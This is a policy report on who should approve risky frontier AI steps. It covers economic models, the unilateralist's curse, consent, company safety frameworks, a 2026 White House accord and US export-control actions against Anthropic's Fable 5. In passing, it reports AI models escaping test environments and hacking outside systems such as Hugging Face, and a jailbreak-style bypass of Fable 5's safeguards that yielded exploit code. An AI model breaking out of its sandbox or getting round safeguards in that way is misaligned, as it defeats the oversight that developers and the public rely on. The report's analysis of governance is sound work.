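Liability also fails if the developer is too optimistic. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) formally models a developer and a regulator who may disagree about the danger. If they agree, and the developer must pay for all the harm it causes, its choices match society's. But a developer that thinks the harm is a tenth as likely as the regulator does will expect to pay a tenth as much. Charging in advance according to the regulator's estimate would require knowing what the developer really believes, and the developer could save money by pretending to be more worried than it was. In the model, a regulator does better by first limiting the system to a small test and then deciding whether to allow wider release. If nobody can reverse a release, the regulator must allow or forbid it at the start.

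This is a good argument for approval, but it assumes that the regulator pursues society's interests. Guerreiro and his co-authors acknowledge that dominant firms may capture the regulator. They also acknowledge that liability looks better when developers know much more than officials and broadly agree with them about the risk.

A government's own limit may also be too high. If a country received half of the gain in the example and a quarter of the loss, its limit would be 0.4 per cent, twice the world's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that weigh only their own interests and finds that a pause becomes rational for them once the risk is high enough. It assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from superintelligence, citing surveys in which 38 to 51.4 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Those figures are for the whole transition, so they can't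 be compared directly with a limit for one step. But even the selfish developer in the first model would refuse a single step that carried a 15 per cent risk. A developer that goes ahead may believe the risk is much lower, or that a rival would create it anyway.

### One yes or one no

Good motives would not be enough to prevent a harmful decision. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can act alone. Each estimates the value of acting, with some error. If acting is harmful, one member who is too optimistic can cause the harm, even if the group's average estimate is about right. A larger group is more likely to contain such a member.

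Suppose five developers can each carry out a harmful plan, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

Giving several bodies a veto creates the opposite problem. If five bodies must all approve a plan, and each independently refuses good plans 10 per cent of the time, together they block 41 per cent of good plans. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. A developer that needs approval from a safety agency, a security agency, a state, a court and its own board could face a similar problem.

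| Rule for five reviewers, each wrong 10% of the time | Bad plan goes ahead | Good plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may approve | 41% | 0.001% |
| All must approve | 0.001% | 41% |
| Three must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A majority vote does well on both counts, but the right rule also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, give a way to choose between requiring one approval and requiring two. If plans that two reviewers disagree about are worth carrying out on average, one approval should be enough; if not, both reviewers should have to approve. Suppose a good plan is worth $200 billion and a bad one has an expected cost of $800 billion, as at the 1 per cent risk above. If each reviewer rejects 10 per cent of good plans and approves 10 per cent of bad ones, requiring both approvals is better unless more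 than 80 per cent of plans are good. Sah and Stiglitz add that extra layers of review take time, so a fast-moving field has to take the delay into account too.

These figures all assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. But reviewers may read the same company report, run the same tests or come from the same few laboratories. If all five always reach the same conclusion, they amount to one reviewer, and every rule in the table gives a 10 per cent error rate. If they share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the rest, the chance that at least one developer wrongly goes ahead falls from 41 to 25 per cent, but the majority's error rate rises from 0.9 to about 5 per cent. Correlation therefore reduces both the unilateralist's curse and the benefit of majority voting. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post criticising the argument,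 gives the example of a population in which 90 per cent take their opinion from one guru. Their agreement is little stronger as evidence than the guru's own view. Agreement between people who usually disagree is stronger evidence, so a second reviewer adds most when it has its own data and methods.

A developer can correct for the unilateralist's curse without an outside decision maker by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, where the typical error in an estimate is 1 unit, a member of a group of four should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 1 unit, rather than more than zero. Members could also agree to let one of them decide, or to hold a vote. But a vote among frontier developers would be biased toward going ahead, because it would leave out anyone who stopped building the technology because they thought it too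 dangerous. National law doesn't necessarily remove the curse either, since the most optimistic country may allow what the others forbid.

The case for conformity has limits. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters have often done good, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that institutions often catch individual mistakes. A chemist can send a doubtful drug candidate forward because years of trials will follow. Similarly, a developer has less reason to distrust its own optimism where effective review already exists. But Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

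### The right to impose a risk

Even a well-informed decision maker with good incentives needs some right to expose other people to danger. On the most demanding view, everyone exposed must consent. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, has the relevant information and agrees voluntarily. A customer who accepts a chatbot's terms of service might meet that standard for some risks to herself, but she can't consent on behalf of her neighbours.

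Requiring everyone's consent to a risk they all share would give each person a veto. If 1,000 people each independently had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about 1 in 23,000. The same rule would forbid ordinary driving, which puts pedestrians at risk without their consent. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Sune Holm examines two ways to avoid this paralysis. The first treats a risk as a violation of someone's rights only above a certain level, which somebody then has to justify. The second allows people to infringe the right if they compensate those they expose. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and compensation looks especially weak for frontier AI, because a catastrophe might kill the victims and bankrupt the developer. In *Risk and Rights*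 (2012), Steigleder tries to balance the rights of people exposed to a risk against the rights of those who create it. That seems closer to how people think about driving, where most of those at risk also benefit from roads and accept similar risks from each other. The exchange is much more unequal when a few companies create a risk for billions of people.

If individual consent is impossible, collective consent is the obvious alternative. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on democratic theory to argue that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that law has special legitimacy because a political community writes it, whereas companies write rules for the public without the public's authorisation.

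Developers' greater knowledge of the technology doesn't give them the right to decide, just as a surgeon's skill doesn't entitle her to operate on someone who refuses. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) likewise argues that even if a superintelligent AI produced better policies, that would not settle whether it had the right to govern. The paper cites John Rawls, who held that political power needs a justification citizens can understand and reasonably accept. A safety case that rests on secret test results would have trouble meeting that standard, whoever approved it.

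The strongest counter-argument is that democracies also impose risks without individual consent. Legislatures set speed limits and authorise nuclear power stations, and the outvoted minority must live with the danger. A developer could add that its work is legal and that elected legislators are free to ban it. Lack of individual consent therefore can't by itself disqualify a company without also disqualifying a parliament. But a parliament can offer an equal vote, public argument, judicial protection and the chance to change course. The chance to change course is worth much less if the harm is permanent, as extinction would be. And the legality of the developer's work shows little public approval if legislators never considered the risk.

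Democratic approval in the United States would also leave out the roughly 96 per cent of the world's people who live elsewhere and have no vote for Congress, even though an American model could harm them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and that the possibility of catastrophe justifies action before the evidence is conclusive. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, advises decision makers to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and broader still when a risk is global. Giving every country a veto would repeat the problem of multiple vetoes on a larger scale. A more workable minimum might be for the decision maker to publish its reasons, count foreign deaths equally with domestic ones, and consult other governments before any irreversible step.

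### A scoring sheet

The sheet below gives a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each test, with 1 for anything in between. Candidates are best scored for one particular step, since a body that can judge a public release may know nothing about internal deployment. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a high score for speed doesn't make up for a low score for knowledge. Where a candidate scores zero, the next question is who could fill the gap. Outside assessors can supply knowledge and a statute can supply authority, but a conflict of interest is harder to fix.

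| Test | Score 0 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Relies on the developer's summary | Runs its own tests and has found flaws the developer missed |
| Incentives | Gains from approval and bears little of the harm | Has similar reasons to avoid wrong approvals and wrong refusals |
| Independence | The applicant or an interested politician can punish a refusal | Has secure funding and tenure, and has refused powerful applicants |
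| Speed | Answers after the step is over, or can't reverse an approval in time | Answers before the step and can act quickly on new evidence |
| Accountability | Gives no reasons and faces no appeal | Publishes reasons, faces appeal, and has a named person who answers for mistakes |
| Right to impose risk | Has no mandate from the people at risk | Has a public mandate that they can change, and weighs harm to outsiders |

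## Leaving the decision to the developer

Developers already make most of these decisions, so this report applies the six tests to them first. How well they do depends partly on who inside the company writes the assessment, who signs it and who can overrule them.

### Who writes, who signs and who can object

Anthropic describes its procedure in detail. Under the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, a risk report goes through four stages:

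1. The company's own specialists assess the risks of its models and write a draft.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outside experts for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report and the comments. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any training or release that depends on it can go ahead.
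4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the trust therefore usually hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. The report needs their approval only when the company relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add little danger because other companies' models would be dangerous anyway.

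Outside review also comes late. A reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to publish comments. The company must commission this review if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board and the trust begin theirs, but a reviewer who disagrees still can't stop the company from going ahead.

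Risk reports come out every three to six months, so many decisions are made between them. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves those individually. If the company concludes that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, by which time the model may have been writing the company's software for weeks.

Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a summary every quarter. At least 200 employees see the complete risk report. These rules help someone who thinks the company has broken its policy more than someone who thinks it has followed the policy and the model is still too dangerous. The second person can criticise the draft, or speak publicly without breaching a non-disparagement agreement, but has no vote.

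Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff conducts the first review and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or someone he designates then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. At all three companies, the final decision rests with executives, an internal committee or the company's own board.

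### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

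| Area | Median score | Score from combining every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |

The gap between the two columns is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow existing practices from other industries. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision.

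These scores measure written promises, so a company's behaviour could be better or worse than its promises. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. But if a framework doesn't specify who decides or what would make them stop, an outsider can't tell afterwards whether the company followed it.

Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Deciding how much risk to tolerate is the value judgment that developers have no special standing to make, and the public and regulators can't easily challenge a limit that the company has never stated. Anthropic's current procedure has staff and outside experts comment on the risk report, but it doesn't include asking the public or a regulator how much risk they would accept. The company does accept that it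 shouldn't always make the final decision, and its policy says the best arrangement would be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised to add more checks of their own. President Trump published the agreement as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, although the signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump signed the agreement with Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

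The text begins from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
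2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

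This would be a real improvement for some companies. The second and fourth layers address governance, where the frameworks had the most room to improve, and a company with no internal audit would have to create one. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

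The auditor's task is also limited to finding out whether the controls are "operating as intended", which leaves open whether the intended controls are strong enough. If a company set out to block half of all attempts to misuse a model and succeeded, the auditor could truthfully give it a clean report. The accord sets no limit on acceptable risk and has no rule about when a company must stop. It also doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings, so a critical report could go only to the board committee.

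Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". He expected the companies to police each other because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Such policing may work for failures that customers can see, but it is less likely to work for a danger inside a laboratory, which rivals may know nothing about.

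Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The board's independence would need checking. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. It also cites a poll from earlier that month in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

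### Warnings and halts

The accord followed a series of accidents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their models had also reached beyond their test environments. In OpenAI's best-known case, its AI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored its own staff's security concerns months earlier. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks.

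On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI halted its own rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television the next day. He added that the company needed to be able to make "very confident safety cases". Rugaber and colleagues attribute the halt to safety concerns but don't say what the danger was, which test revealed it or who made the decision. An outsider can't tell from their account whether OpenAI's framework required the halt or Altman simply thought it wise, and a competitor couldn't use it to look for the same fault in its own model.

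At Anthropic, the warning came from the company's own policy, which sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if progress in AI capabilities doubles in speed, or the company expects it to, with automation as a plausible main cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. For example, if models normally improved ninefold in a year on some measure of effective scale, they would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

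In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) notes that the announcement came shortly before the company's stock market listing. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

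Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It requires stronger measures, such as logging and analysing all critical development work, carrying out ambitious security projects and having an outsider review the risk report. The company promises to delay development in only one situation, when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It would then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but the promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

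Two weeks after the filing, Mills's Axios report on the employees' fears described the strongest internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones, and hard to contain or control in internal tests. Her sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't represent the views of two large companies. But they included people close to the evidence, and they spoke despite having reasons to keep quiet. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher had already resigned in September with a warning about the threat to humanity. Within days, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down.

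On 30 November, Anthropic announced a halt of its own. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, described a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the first stage of training the next model. A company could easily take one of these steps in the plan without the other. The pause on release responds directly to the employees' fears. Neither measure stops staff from using the powerful models the company already has.

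### Why the developer might be the best judge

These cases are the best evidence for leaving the decision to the company. OpenAI halted its rollout without a hearing, a statute or a government order. Anthropic acted on a forecast, which would be hard for a regulator that had to justify every refusal in court. An outside body might not have known that the models existed, and it could not easily keep up with a model that changes daily.

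Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Caution may even raise a company's share price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. Investors may have trusted the company more, or they may have guessed that the delayed model was unusually powerful.

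That makes the pause weaker evidence of self-restraint, because the company may have given up little. A delay that loses customers to a rival is a harder test, because the incentives against it are much stronger. As the earlier example of private gain and shared loss showed, a selfish developer could accept a far higher risk than society should. Huamani and Chan name competition, profit and opposition from the White House as obstacles to slowing down. OpenAI did, however, put off its stock market listing while it worked on safety.

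A developer can also change the rules that restrain it. GovAI says that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. By July it had issued four more versions of the policy. Anthropic's August risk report lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revisions make a policy stronger, and rules in a field that moves this fast need revising. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes and the company's own board approves them, while the trust is only consulted.

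Anthropic's reason for the February change was that if careful companies stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful ones lose their influence. But every company can use the same argument. Suppose three developers each create an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, or about 3 per cent together. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would only reduce the total to about 2 per cent, or not reduce it at all if its customers moved to a rival and their move made that rival's models riskier. If all three continue for this reason, the public still faces the full 3 per cent risk. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

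On the scoring sheet, a developer gets 2 for knowledge, 2 for speed and 0 for incentives. It also gets 0 for its right to impose risk, because the people in danger gave it no mandate. Independence is 0 when executives judge their own plan, though a board or trust that had refused them before might raise it to 1. Accountability is at most 1. Anthropic publishes its reasons and has a named officer, but nobody outside the company can appeal its decisions.

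A shared testing body could keep the companies' knowledge while reducing the conflict of interest. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came up with the idea and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could stop one company from quietly lowering its standards, but it would still leave the public out if the companies wrote the standards together. Amodei has gone further and asked for the US government to have the power to halt frontier development temporarily, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026).

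### How to tell whether self-restraint is failing

The number of halts a company announces is a poor test of whether it stops dangerous models. Two companies could each announce two halts in a year, even if one had two dangerous models and stopped both while the other had ten and released eight. A better test is what companies do when their own rules become inconvenient.

| Sign of failure | Position in December 2026 |
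|---|---|
| A company weakens a rule shortly before the rule would bind it | Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February and met its threshold for automated research in November |
| Managers overrule safety staff and an accident follows | The New York Times reported this at OpenAI |
| Similar accidents keep happening | Anthropic has disclosed four cases of Claude models entering outside systems |
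| A pause ends on time although the safety work is unfinished | Anthropic's delayed training run is due to start in January 2027 |
| Promised checks never appear | The accord set no deadline for appointing auditors or board committees |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. Anthropic explained its February change publicly, and a company that discloses four accidents may be more honest than one that discloses none. The report about OpenAI is more worrying, because it suggests that the people with the best information gave a warning and the company's decision process failed to use it.

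Anthropic's actions in January 2027 will be a fairly clear test of leaving the decision to the developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish policy proposals on the speed of AI research by the middle of that month, around the time its training run is due to start. If Anthropic explains which security improvements it was waiting for and shows that it has made them, the delay will look like a working safeguard. The evidence would be stronger if a company kept a finished, profitable model off the market for months while a rival sold something similar.

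## Review by the executive branch: the United States in 2026

On 12 June 2026, more than three months before the companies signed their accord at the White House, the US government forced a frontier model off the market. It did so ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any power to license AI models. Two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to hold back another model. These two cases are the best evidence so far of how a government might judge a developer's plans, but both concern only the release of a model and the danger of cyberattacks.

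### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government and private computer systems. Its third section deals with new AI models. It gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with four parts:

1. Classified tests measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, makes that determination after consulting other officials.
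2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead this work. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies they have to consult.

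An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones. The final version asks for at most 30 days and sets no minimum. That period covers only the time before release to partners, so the public may wait longer.

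The process has a narrow scope. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus would not qualify. Access is also tied to a planned release, so the process does not cover internal use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the process will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, expected the definition of a covered model to be the hardest part to get right.

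Under the final provision of the order's section on models, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what that section authorises, and a later clause preserves any powers that other laws give to government departments. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so if a department used an older law to demand a licence, the developer couldn't sue for breach of the order.

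### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, which was released to the public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's cyber defence programme. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch.

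Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to let foreign nationals anywhere use either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited export control laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

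A user's nationality has little to do with the danger. The letter would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 while barring a foreign hospital that wanted to find flaws in its own software. It had the effect of a recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same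 tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit. The company concluded that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases.

They also disagree about how the company behaved. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had brushed off the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that it had never refused to fix anything. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new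 order.

Anthropic's account of the flaw's severity is the better supported of the two. The company has an obvious interest in being believed, but it named the models it compared, and Amazon and the government have the original report and could contradict it. The government has published no analysis of its own, though it may have evidence it can't reveal.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). He also said no other department had needed to review the letter. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but a private letter telling one company it needs a licence doesn't require their formal agreement. Imposing the requirement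 therefore involved fewer departments than granting a licence under it normally would.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick during the negotiations, and officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

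Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It says that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, at the price of blocking more harmless programming work. The company also made four promises to the government:

- to give it earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
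- to tell it quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that a letter from Lutnick goes further, stating that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and collaborate with the government on future releases. The dispute was about one flaw in one model, but the reported agreement also gave officials a role in models that Anthropic hadn't yet built.

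### GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6 reached the public, OpenAI received a request from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, to release the model only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

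The preview began on 26 June. About 20 partners had access, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI said it sent the government names and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had agreed to the arrangement because this seemed the best route to a broad release within weeks. It also said it did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default, since limiting access kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

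OpenAI had already applied its own framework and found that Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, was below the "Critical" level for cyber risk, because the model had found bugs in two web browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack on its own. The company accepted that such tests can't capture every use of a model, and gave this as one reason for the phased release. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the delay the government caused and how much OpenAI would have chosen anyway.

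CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a "green light" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with the administration, but he did not describe them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the changes fixed a dangerous flaw or only reassured officials.

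### Did the government approve these models?

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had received no approval because "No such permission is required or granted". The official added that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". A week earlier, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

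Both statements could be true, because they concern different models. Anthropic legally needed a licence to let foreigners use Fable 5, so "approve" fairly describes Lutnick's decision to drop that requirement. OpenAI was under no such order and could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

But refusing would have been risky for OpenAI, whose main rival had just lost its best model overnight. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the path in the June order. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, called the result "a backdoor licensing regime".

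The government kept some control after the formal restrictions ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials on which other partners could have Mythos 5. CNBC's sources said that by mid-July the administration was deciding who got early access to both companies' strongest models, through a programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House still described participation as voluntary.

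If participation is voluntary, a company has no formal refusal to appeal against, and officials can deny responsibility if a model causes harm after they have tested it.

### The August framework

The June order promised a more regular process, and a White House official said on 3 August that the testing framework was ready. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not released the framework, the measures it would use in testing or the date when companies would start using the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration also would not say who had seen it.

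Some details came out after officials met more than ten companies on 4 August. The framework applies only to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service or a partner's. It exempts models whose weights anyone can download, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Officials also encouraged companies to share a model as close to its public release as possible, according to Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. Testers would then see something close to the final product, but the developer would have little time to fix any problems they found.

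The exemption is easier to defend as a response to the current risk than as a permanent rule. Open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, and a voluntary American scheme could hardly have bound Chinese developers. But nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so an open model as capable as Fable 5 would need review before release more than Fable 5 did.

It was also unclear who ran the process. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together. The agencies' roles in the summer's two cases did not closely match those in the order.

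| Body | Role in the order | Known part in the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Joint lead; decides which models are covered | Little public information |
| Treasury | Joint lead | Its secretary took part in the talks with OpenAI |
| CISA | Joint lead | Little public information |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Adviser to the leads | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Its director advises the leads | Joined the request to OpenAI |
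| Commerce Department | Adviser to the leads | Restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5; tested models through CAISI |
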